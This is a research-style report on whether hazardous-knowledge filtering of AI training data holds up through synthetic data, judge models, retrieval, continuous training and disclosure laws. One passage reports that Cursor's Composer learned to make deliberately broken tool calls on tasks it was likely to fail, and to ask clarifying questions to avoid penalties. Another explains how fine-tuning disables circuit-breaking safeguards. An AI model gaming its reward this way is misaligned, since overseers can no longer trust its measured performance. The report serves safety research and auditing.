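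Transmitting a trait takes much less information than transmitting a body of knowledge. Recording which of 60 prompts survive a filter takes 60 bits, which is enough to signal a preference but far too little to encode a virology paper. These studies do not show that models can pick up dangerous facts from arithmetic exercises. If filtering left some dangerous knowledge in a model, a shift in its willingness to answer still matters, because it may now respond to questions it would otherwise refuse.

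### Letting another model select or score data

Developers also use outside models as judges that select or score training material but don't write it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces the ancestry of four model releases and gives several examples. A classifier chose the mathematical web pages for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. The classifier was trained on ratings of educational value from Meta's Llama 3, which SmolLM3's documentation doesn't mention. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning, where there was no reference answer to check them against.

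A judge only chooses among existing texts, so selection alone should not bring back a subject that the developer removed from all of them. Picking the best of eight answers supplies at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3).

Using other models in training can make a weak filter less effective. If a quality classifier favours dense scientific writing, borderline biology that got past the filter will make up a larger share of the training data. In reinforcement learning, a judge with more knowledge of biology than the student can reward the student's correct guesses, although the student learns few facts from a score alone.

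Filters for hazardous data often depend on another model as well. A language model vetted the terms for O'Brien's blocklist. If it had misjudged a group of related terms, the filter would have let the matching documents through, and an auditor who reran the same code would have got the same result.

### How far the chains reach

Adhikesaven and colleagues built a tool called ModSleuth to trace these relationships. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in stages:

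1. It gathers the official public material on a release, such as technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts.
2. It lists every model and dataset that the material mentions and works out which names refer to the same thing. "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper might mean any of several checkpoints.
3. It records each dependency as a link, with a description and supporting excerpts, and rejects links that have no evidence.
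4. It repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found, and so works back through the ancestry.

The tool separates direct dependencies, which affect the weights or the training data, from indirect ones, such as a benchmark that guided a design decision. The team applied it to Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3 and DR Tulu, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. It recovered 1,060 dependencies that passed a check, compared with 314 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the best general-purpose system given the same task.

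A Claude model did the checking by reading the cited evidence, and the team acknowledges that the tool and its checker may therefore share some mistakes. It is also unclear how many dependencies the tool missed, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. The researchers tried to make one by hand for a single model, but it was still far from complete after many hours.

A wider count that includes links found while tracing the other releases has 1,654 dependencies. Of these, 350 are operations on data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it, and only 28 pass through weights. The table splits them by release. Some links belong to more than one release, so the columns add up to slightly more than the totals.

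| Release | Data-operation links | Weight links | Ancestors | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Instruct) | 96 | 4 | 409 | 8 steps |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 266 | 20 | 465 | 5 steps |
| DR Tulu | 8 | 3 | 17 | 2 steps |
| SmolLM3 (Base) | 13 | 3 | 78 | 3 steps |

The link counts are for whole releases, and the last two columns describe the variant named in brackets. A model's ancestors are all the models and datasets it depends on, directly or indirectly. Olmo 3's base model has 181 ancestors, and its longest chain is four steps. Olmo 3 Instruct has 409, so at least 228 enter after the base model, and an audit that stopped at the base model would miss them.

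The counts don't measure how much knowledge each link transfers. Composer 2's single weight link to Kimi K2.5 probably matters more than all of SmolLM3's data-operation links together. Data operations deserve attention because they are common and easy to overlook.

Two of ModSleuth's findings show how an ancestor model can be easy to miss. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes its generated training data to OpenAI models. Its appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, another Allen Institute system, and ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. That makes Claude a likely ancestor, though a default setting doesn't prove which model ran. In the other case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote code for Olmo 3's mid-training, and the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models inherited the result, but their model cards don't mention it. Even the models' developers didn't know about some of the dependencies.

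About 23% of the links that ModSleuth recorded were supported only by training code or scripts, so reading papers alone would miss them.

ModSleuth also found that Nvidia handled data related to SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks a model to fix real software bugs, in opposite ways for two of its models. For Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia removed fine-tuning examples from any code repository that appears in the test. For Nemotron 3 Super, it used data derived from the test in reinforcement learning, then reported the model's score on the same test. Test questions are not dangerous, but hazardous documents could reach one model in the same way even if the developer excluded them from another.

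A model's output can also reach later models through a released dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Nvidia used a Qwen3 model to rephrase and translate web text for a dataset called Nemotron-CC-v2.1. That dataset is part of the pretraining corpus described in *Motif 3* (2026), and Nemotron data makes up about 70% of the corpus's 12.5 trillion tokens. The corpus therefore contains text from a model that Motif's developers did not need to run themselves. Other reports are less specific. The data section of *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes new synthetic data to "stronger open-source models" and the developer's own models, but an auditor would need their names and versions.

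These findings cover only declared links. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their graph a lower bound and warn that a model can seem to have few ancestors because its developer published little. Qwen models feed directly into 167 other models and datasets in the graph, more than any other family the team lists, but Alibaba has released much less about their training than the Allen Institute has about Olmo 3. Many chains can probably be traced only as far as a model whose corpus no outsider has seen.

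### Inheritance between datasets

Datasets also inherit from one another, as Li and colleagues found by tracing post-training data back from 83 widely used datasets. Software agents built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each dataset's documentation, papers and code pages to identify its sources, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links.

Test questions can leak into a dataset through other datasets. Caco-1.3M, a dataset of worked solutions, contains about 38% of Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, although Caco-1.3M's makers never added the benchmark. The problems came from two other datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which included them directly. Nineteen datasets contained questions from at least one of five benchmarks. A hazardous paper in an upstream dataset could spread in the same way, and the final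 dataset's documentation would not list it.

Matching software loses track of a passage once a model has rewritten or expanded it, but tracing ancestry can still link the new dataset to the original. Li and colleagues can follow only the sources that dataset makers report, however, and they stopped tracing when they reached a dataset released before 2020.

Only 44 of the datasets in the graph count as science, and only 16% of the links into them come from other science datasets. The rest come from general, code and mathematics collections. An auditor looking for hazardous biology in post-training data might therefore have to search many datasets whose names and descriptions don't mention science.

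## Does retrieval undo the filtering?

Every route so far changes the model's weights. Retrieval doesn't change them, but it can give the model text that filtering removed when someone asks a question. It is less clear how much danger this adds, because anyone who can give the model a document can also read it.

### What retrieval changes

When a model answers with fetched text in its input, the probability of an answer *a* is

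π(*a* | *q*, *d*; θ)

where *q* is the question, *d* is the fetched text and θ is the weights. Training sets θ, and a filter on training data can affect nothing else. The person or software running the model chooses *d*, usually long after any audit, and can choose a different *d* for every question. Even an auditor who had read all the text that ever changed the weights would know nothing about *d*.

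The effect is also temporary. If the user opens a new conversation without the document, the filtered model is as ignorant as before.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the papers they had used to build their filter and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write multiple-choice questions from them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a nonexpert would find hard without it but trivial with it. They tested each model "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

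The filtered models scored close to chance closed-book and slightly below the unfiltered baseline open-book. O'Brien and colleagues published the scores as a bar chart without exact figures, so the size of the open-book gap is uncertain. They suggest in their blog post that a model may do best when it has knowledge in both its weights and its prompt.

Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, changed the open-book result. Filtered models with this safeguard mostly failed to answer correctly even when they were given the answer. Circuit breaking trains small add-ons at six of the model's layers. The add-ons learn to leave the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) unchanged on harmless text and to push them in an unrelated direction on hazardous text. Because the subject of the text triggers this change, it happens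 whether the model remembers a passage or has just read it.

The filter keeps knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking stops the model from using knowledge in the prompt. But no model in the study, with either safeguard or both, withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. Fine-tuning quickly disables circuit breaking, and the document in the prompt then supplies the knowledge the filter removed.

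This matters mainly for open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights private can stop outsiders from fine-tuning them and can check what goes into the prompt.

### What the test leaves out

The open-book test is easy by design, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that the abstract made trivial. A high score therefore shows that the model can find an answer in a paragraph. They describe the setup as "perfect retrieval", meaning that the model never has to deal with missing, misleading or contradictory documents.

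A real search is harder than an open-book test, and a filtered model might do worse at it than its open-book scores suggest. A model needs background knowledge to choose search terms, tell a good source from a bad one and notice when two papers disagree. Rathi and Radford's filtered model, which described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, would probably struggle to pick the right medical paper from a page of search results.

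The models in the open-book test were also small and scored about 45% or less on a broad test of academic knowledge. A much larger model with the same gap in its knowledge might work out far more from the same page.

Nobody appears to have tested a thoroughly filtered language model with a live search engine. The nearest case is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss with a web browser, but that model had considerable knowledge of biology.

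Researchers could run a more informative version with O'Brien's already published models. They could give the models a fixed library in which some papers are relevant, most are not and a few are wrong, and then ask questions that take two or three papers to answer. If the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on such questions, filtering would still have some value for a model with a search tool.

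### Couldn't a person just read the paper?

O'Brien and colleagues make this argument themselves in a footnote. They write that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, the model probably adds little, since a person could use the same tool directly.

Older evidence gives the argument some support. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compares participants who had GPT-4 and the internet with participants who had only the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students, gains that OpenAI called mild.

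Newer models seem to help much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and tasks related to biosecurity. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, and the rest had only the internet, with AI search features off. The participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which suggests that asking a model helps more than reading the sources.

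One task, a virology design challenge, comes close to the retrieval question. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper the task depended on, so nobody had to search for it. They describe the comparison as closer to reading a paper with or without a model's help, and expect that providing the paper reduced the models' advantage.

The study had only 57 participants, and they knew which group they were in. A few found some of the test questions online. The novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Participants did the tasks on a computer, so the results provide little evidence about laboratory skill.

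For a filtered model, the bigger problem is that none of the models was a thoroughly filtered one. Let *N* be a novice's score with the internet alone, *F* the score with a filtered model that can search, and *U* the score with an unfiltered model that can search. Then

*U* − *N* = (*U* − *F*) + (*F* − *N*)

Zhang's team measured the left-hand side and found it large. The argument over retrieval depends on how that total splits between the two terms on the right. The first term is what the filter still prevents when search is available. The second, *F* − *N*, is the help that a filtered model gives by finding, combining and explaining documents. The footnote amounts to a guess that this second term is small.

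There is some reason to think the first term is substantial. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, and the models apparently answered the multiple-choice benchmarks without a search tool. If so, those scores came from knowledge in the weights, which is the part a filter removes. But a model may need little stored virology to explain a difficult paper at a novice's level, answer follow-up questions and relate it to a second paper, which a search engine doesn't do.

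Measuring *F* would require a third group of novices and a strong model with a thorough filter. Such a model is hard to find, since the public filtered models are so weak that a novice would probably do better without them.

Retrieval can also find only published text. It undermines filtering less for practical know-how, such as how to recognise a failing experiment, which may be scattered across forum posts and lecture notes that no single search would bring together.

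### A restricted library

The same property can be useful to a provider that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a provider could train one filtered model for all users and connect it to a library of dual-use papers only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

Supplying the documents through retrieval keeps the knowledge out of the weights, unlike Lee and colleagues' marker method. Someone who stole the weights would still need the documents, because the model never learned the subject.

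Restricting the library works only if the model can't get the same papers elsewhere. The papers behind the open-book test come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and an ordinary web search would turn up many of them. For untrusted users, a provider would also have to screen search results and uploaded files, or add something like circuit breaking. That is practical on the provider's own servers, where it already controls the tools.

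### When reading becomes training

Text from a conversation becomes training data when a developer updates the weights from a record of it. European disclosure rules make the same distinction. In practice, a passage can become training data without anybody deciding that it should.

Text stored for retrieval can also be used for training, as ChatGPT's memory feature shows. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chat history, and deleting a chat does not delete a memory taken from it. ChatGPT retrieves these memories in later conversations, which does not change the model's weights. But according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may also use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations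 unless they opt out.

A sentence from a virology paper could therefore end up in a chat log, a memory and a training set. The user can delete the chat log and the memory, but if OpenAI has already trained on the sentence, deleting them does not change the model's weights.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on a consumer user's whole conversation if the user allows it, including data from its Chrome browser extension. It excludes the raw content of connectors, which are links to outside services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the chat. So a paper that Claude reads through the Google Drive connector stays out of the training data, but it can be included if the user pastes it into the chat.

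When Claude reads a paper through a connector and writes a detailed summary, the summary is part of the conversation rather than raw connector content. On a plain reading of the rule, Anthropic could train on it. Training on the summary without the paper in context would be a form of context distillation.

Anthropic may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to improve its detection of misuse, including by training models for its safeguards team, even if the user hasn't opted in. The most hazardous conversations might therefore train a safety classifier but not Claude itself. An auditor would want to confirm that the classifier's training data stays separate from Claude's.

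### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, the maker of Composer 2, has published the clearest account of frequent training on live use. Most of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. But it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so the company also trains on real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

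1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It turns the users' responses into reward signals.
3. It calculates an update to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint to users, and the cycle starts again.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, where rolling out a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took only 1.5 to 2 hours. The short cycle helps because reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the data, and a long delay lets the two diverge.

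The gains from each comparison are modest but useful. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store and train on their prompts, editor actions and code. A customer that turns Privacy Mode off can therefore add a new source of text to a model's training data.

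This case probably poses little hazard. Most of the text is code, and what users do with an edit carries little information. Facts from users' files would presumably reach the weights mainly where the model restates them. But some of Cursor's customers may well write software for biology laboratories, and Jackson and colleagues mention no filter on subject matter. The tests they describe check for regressions, so they would not detect that a model had learned something extra.

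Live training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developers don't intend. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. An audit of an earlier checkpoint would have missed both problems. The team caught the second by monitoring the model's behaviour, and fixed both.

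### An audit made on one date

If an auditor examines a model's complete training history and signs a report on 1 March, the model could go through 144 more updates by the end of the month at Cursor's fastest pace. If each cycle used 2 billion tokens, the lowest figure consistent with "billions", the developer would have processed 288 billion tokens that the auditor never saw. That is about as much text as Olmo 3's 32B model was trained on in its mid-training and long-context stages combined. The comparison overstates how much the model learns, because normally only the model's own words in those sessions would be training targets.

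The 1 March report would remain correct about the checkpoint the auditor examined, but it would apply less and less to the model customers were using under the same name. Cursor also hopes to adapt Composer to particular organisations, and if it uses separate weights for each, the audited model would have many different successors at once.

As models improve, they may also need less later text to regain a filtered skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models without the learning signal for one skill, then restored it. In chess, where the skill was responding to check, the model then needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the tokens that a new model would need to reach the same level. Counting a short warm-up on other data raises the range to 3.1% to 7.5%.

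As a control, the researchers scrambled the moves so that the rule was just as hard but no longer matched real chess. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule. The saving was therefore at least partly specific to the real skill, which the models had largely picked up from the rest of the game. Models that were better at everything else needed less data. Marosi and Antal saw the same pattern with a programming language that they had mostly filtered out of a 7-billion-weight model's training text.

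It is uncertain how far this carries over to hazardous biology. A model can work out much of a chess rule from other positions, but it can't deduce the result of a particular experiment. In the chess runs above, the model also still read the replies to check, though it wasn't trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal returned the data through next-token prediction, which teaches facts far more directly than feedback on an edit does, so their result is more relevant to a developer that fine-tunes on stored conversations than to Cursor's method. For such a developer, an amount of leaked text that was harmless for one model might be harmful for its successor.

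A developer that updates its model this often could filter each batch before training on it. O'Brien's team ran its two-step filter over about 550 billion tokens in a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. At that rate, 5 billion tokens would take about 20 minutes, well within a five-hour cycle. The team built its blocklist from scientific papers, though, and the filter would probably need new terms and a retrained classifier to work on chat messages and code.

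## What do laws and developers disclose about the later stages?

European Union law requires companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the training data from every stage, and California has a similar law. Neither law requires companies to list the data separately for each stage, and neither mentions filters for hazardous knowledge. Developers sometimes describe such filters in model cards, the documents they publish with a release. OpenAI's description for its gpt-oss models is the clearest of these, but it covers only pretraining.

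### What the European Commission asks for

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who releases a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, even if the weights are free to download. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains and explains the form that providers must fill in.

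Providers have to include data from "all stages of the model training, from pre-training to post-training", so mid-training mixes, long documents and fine-tuning examples all count. Text that a model only retrieves while in use does not count "unless the model actively learns from this input data". The Commission acknowledges that retrieved text can significantly influence the output, and providers may mention it in the optional boxes.

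However, the form sorts data by where the developer got it, so pretraining and fine-tuning text can share one entry.

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
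| Pages the provider crawled | Crawler, dates, types of site and the top 10% of domain names by size (fewer for small companies) |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Text written by other models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise some information about them |
| Anything else, including data from hired labellers | A description in prose |

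Suppose a developer buys virology papers from a private database and uses them only for fine-tuning. Unless the purchase is public knowledge, the developer can describe the papers in general terms, in the same box as private data it bought for pretraining.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the model trained on. If all 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main corpus counted as public datasets, the threshold would be about 178 billion tokens. The model's entire mid-training mix is only 100 billion tokens, so a developer with a similar recipe could avoid naming any dataset that appears only in mid-training.

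Developers can also fill in the form without naming every model that wrote their data. Motif 3's corpus, for example, includes web text that an Alibaba model rewrote for a public Nvidia dataset. Developers report public synthetic datasets with the other public datasets, so Motif's developers could list Nvidia's dataset without naming the Alibaba model, and readers would have to find it in the dataset's documentation.

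Reinforcement learning fits the form poorly. The Commission mentions AI feedback and data that people generate for reinforcement learning, but the form has no entry for environments or for web pages and files that a model reads while it trains.

The provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The amount is a single total for all sources and stages. Olmo 3 falls in the middle range with or without its later stages. DeepSeek's V3 was already in the top range at 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 839 billion that DeepSeek added for V3.1 would not change the answer. Developers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which probably include a continuing stream of user sessions.

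The European Commission doesn't require developers to disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources", because it wants to protect trade secrets. The think tank Open Future had pressed for precise sizes. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes the coverage of every stage but complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges.

### Modified models and updates

If a company modifies someone else's model enough to count as the provider of the result, it reports only the data it added, but it must also name the original model and link to that model's summary if one exists. If Cursor's changes to Kimi K2.5 were large enough for this rule to apply, it would have to name that model, which it left out of its Composer 2 launch announcement.

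There may be no summary to link to if the original model was released before 2 August 2025, because its provider has until 2 August 2027 to publish one. The provider may also leave out information that it can't recover without disproportionate effort, as long as it states and justifies the gap. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found that the summary for SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model from which Hugging Face had made it. They assumed that the earlier model was released before the 2025 cutoff, but were unsure how the law applies in that case.

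A developer that trains its own model further has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a "materially significant update". At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a developer would produce roughly 880 checkpoints in six months. But the form requires a developer to disclose that a model trains continuously on new data, so readers would know the summary might be out of date.

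### Enforcement and purpose

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a model trained on a particular work, so an incomplete summary could go unnoticed.

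Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the category for the most advanced models, received additional questions. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. It may learn more in private than the public summaries contain, including about hazardous data.

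The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights and to help people find out about the use of their personal data. It also mentions discrimination, competition and scientific research. The research aim comes closest to safety, since the Commission hopes academics will be able to assess "potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

The form's only mandatory entry on removing harmful material concerns illegal content. The Commission's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. A published paper on how a virus spreads is normally legal, so a hazardous-data filter that removed it would fall outside this entry. A provider could describe the filter in an optional box for other information about data processing.

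Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency mandates won't bring accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. This applies well to a hazardous-data filter, where an outsider most needs to know what the developer counted as hazardous and where it set the threshold. The Commission deliberately keeps confidential the details of how providers curate their data.

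### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release. OpenAI ticks the box for more than 10 trillion text tokens. The summary does not break the data down by training stage or mention biology or chemistry.

OpenAI says that its web crawling ended in about May 2026 but that it collected some data as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. That late data must have come from somewhere other than the crawl, and most of it probably went into post-training, since there was little time left for anything else. An audit of only the crawled corpus would have missed it.

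OpenAI says GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were among its own models that generated synthetic training data for Astra. It says "specialized internal and third-party models" also generated data, but does not name them. OpenAI used all these models partly to fill gaps in domains where specialised data is scarce. It does not say how much data they generated.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4 as a source of GPT-5.5's synthetic data, so GPT-5.4's output reached Astra both directly and through GPT-5.5. The Commission's form calls for links to the summaries of models used to generate synthetic data, but OpenAI provides none.

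OpenAI describes data from vendors in two sentences. It says that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and cites experienced professionals who produced examples of knowledge work. An auditor would want to know whether any of those professionals were biologists, and whether their work was used as fine-tuning answers, scoring rubrics or reinforcement-learning tasks. OpenAI describes other private data even more briefly, as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

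For crawled pages, the form requires the top 10% of domain names. OpenAI instead lists types of sites, beginning with "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". Their names would be useful to an auditor because these sites are the most likely to hold hazardous papers.

OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing. It ticks "No" for training on users' interactions with the AI model but "Yes" for training on their interactions with its other services, and gives ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean Astra itself, which the public could not use before its release.

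OpenAI describes the text as a whole, including synthetic and human-written data, as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and repeats the point for public datasets and crawled pages. The separate entries for private, synthetic and vendor-made data don't mention safety filtering, but this is weak evidence of a gap because the general statement covers them too. OpenAI doesn't define "safety", which could refer to sexual content, malware or virology. An auditor could not learn from the summary whether a hazardous-data filter existed, let alone whether it ran on the synthetic data.

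OpenAI also applies the summary to Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary for several models if the contents would be identical, but the provider has to specify which models it covers. On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card (OpenAI's name for a release's safety report). It is unclear whether these two count as later releases in Astra's lifecycle. If they do, OpenAI wrote their summary before releasing them, and would have to update it if later training made the contents inaccurate.

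The GPT-5.5 summary has almost the same wording, apart from names and dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the EU on 23 April 2026 but dated the first version of the summary 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

### How good are the published summaries?

Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any training data summaries. All three have since published some. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tracks the summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It has found 80 and graded 64 of them, but could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one.

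The 46 include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and two versions of GPT-5.6, one of the models that wrote data for Astra. They also include gpt-oss, the model family covered by OpenAI's most specific statement about filtering hazardous data. The lab calls this list preliminary, and summaries are hard to find because developers put them in different places.

In the grading system designed by Blankvoort and colleagues, evaluators score the answers to 242 questions about a summary as 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiply each score by a weight for the question's importance. Each question covers one of eight sections, such as user data or crawled data, and one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. The evaluators average the scores within each section, then average the sections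 and convert the result into a letter grade.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 summaries | 7 summaries |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

All six graded OpenAI summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. All eight graded Claude summaries also received D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus.

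The grades are based on the Commission's form, so a good grade doesn't show that a developer has disclosed its hazardous-data filtering. Bria AI's summary for an image model gets B+ and A+, partly because Bria trains only on licensed data, and providers have to disclose very little about such data. Much post-training data belongs in the section on synthetic and miscellaneous data, which is only one of eight. SmolLM3 initially scored 0% for usefulness in that section, where Hugging Face had left out a field and put its contents in the next one, but it still received B+ overall.

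The evaluators count the optional boxes as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who disclose more than required. A developer that used the last box to describe its hazardous-data filter would presumably score slightly higher.

### California's law on fine-tuning data

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Its text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning", so fine-tuning data clearly counts. The definition doesn't name preference training or reinforcement learning, but it could still cover them because it uses the word "includes".

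A developer must post its documentation before each release and before each substantial modification, which can include retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes performance. This is stricter than the European schedule, which allows up to six months for smaller updates.

The law lists 12 topics, and two would help an auditor more than anything on the European form. Developers must disclose whether they cleaned or processed the datasets, and why. On a plain reading, a developer that removed hazardous biology data would have to mention it. Developers must also give the dates when they first used the datasets. With a date for each dataset, a reader could work out which ones arrived after pretraining. However, the law only requires a "high-level summary", so a developer might give one range of dates for everything.

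California requires less in other ways. A developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data but need not name the model that generated it. The 12 topics also don't include the model a developer started from, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model could apparently describe its own data without mentioning the original model.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California disclosure groups data from across its systems into a few broad sources. A reader therefore can't tell which data went into which model, let alone which stage of training.

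The law sets no penalties of its own, but a legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging the disclosure requirement as compelled speech and argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case proceeds. The appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

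### What developers write about filtering by stage

The laws don't require developers to name the stage at which they filtered for hazards, but developers can choose to. The table compares what OpenAI and Google have published. For the two system cards, it covers the section on data and training.

| Document | Statement about filtering | Stage named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss model card (2025) | Removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" | Pretraining |
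| Gemma 3 report (2025) | Filtered the data to reduce harmful output | Pretraining |
| GPT-5.5 system card (April 2026) | "rigorous filtering", plus safety classifiers to reduce "harmful or sensitive content" | None |
| GPT-6 Astra system card (September 2026) | "filtered through our data processing pipeline" | None |
| GPT-6 Astra training summary (September 2026) | "filtered for quality and safety" | None |

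Only the gpt-oss card refers to biosecurity. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives sexual content involving minors as its example of what the safety classifiers target. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is shorter and mentions only one purpose for the filtering, reducing personal information.

The difference between the gpt-oss and Astra cards may come from how OpenAI releases the models. Filtering matters most for open-weight models such as gpt-oss. OpenAI runs Astra on its own servers, so it has less reason to describe a filter. It might still filter Astra's training data, possibly at every stage.

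OpenAI does name stages when it describes other safety work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes part of Astra's better alignment to changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". Changing the data's composition could involve removing text, but OpenAI presents this work as aimed at the model's behaviour, not its knowledge.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among the model's data sources. The quoted passage describes where the data came from but not whether Google filtered the synthetic data for hazards.

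A developer could make a more useful statement without revealing much about its recipe. For example, O'Brien and colleagues could write in the optional box on the European form that they ran a biology filter on both the pretraining corpus and the annealing mix. A commercial developer could report the filters it ran on each later dataset and list any datasets it had not filtered.

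## What must a lineage record contain to cover the whole training history?

A lineage record covers the whole training history if an auditor can trace every change from the released weights back to the random initial weights and find the data behind each change. The European form and the Californian law require developers to disclose what kinds of data they used, but an auditor also needs to know which data went into each training step, because filtering one dataset doesn't clean the others.

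### The record as a graph

Such a record is easiest to follow as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The nodes are checkpoints, datasets, reinforcement-learning environments, and other models that wrote, filtered or scored something. Each link is an operation that takes one or more nodes and produces a new one:

- Training takes a checkpoint and a dataset (or an environment) and produces a new checkpoint.
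- Merging takes several checkpoints and produces one.
- Generation takes a model, some prompts and often a source text, and produces a dataset.
- Filtering takes a dataset and usually a classifier, and produces a smaller dataset.
- Conversion takes a checkpoint and saves it in another file format or at lower numerical precision.

Conversion does not train the model, but it changes the bytes of the file. Without a link for it in the lineage record, nobody could match the file that users download to the checkpoint that training produced.

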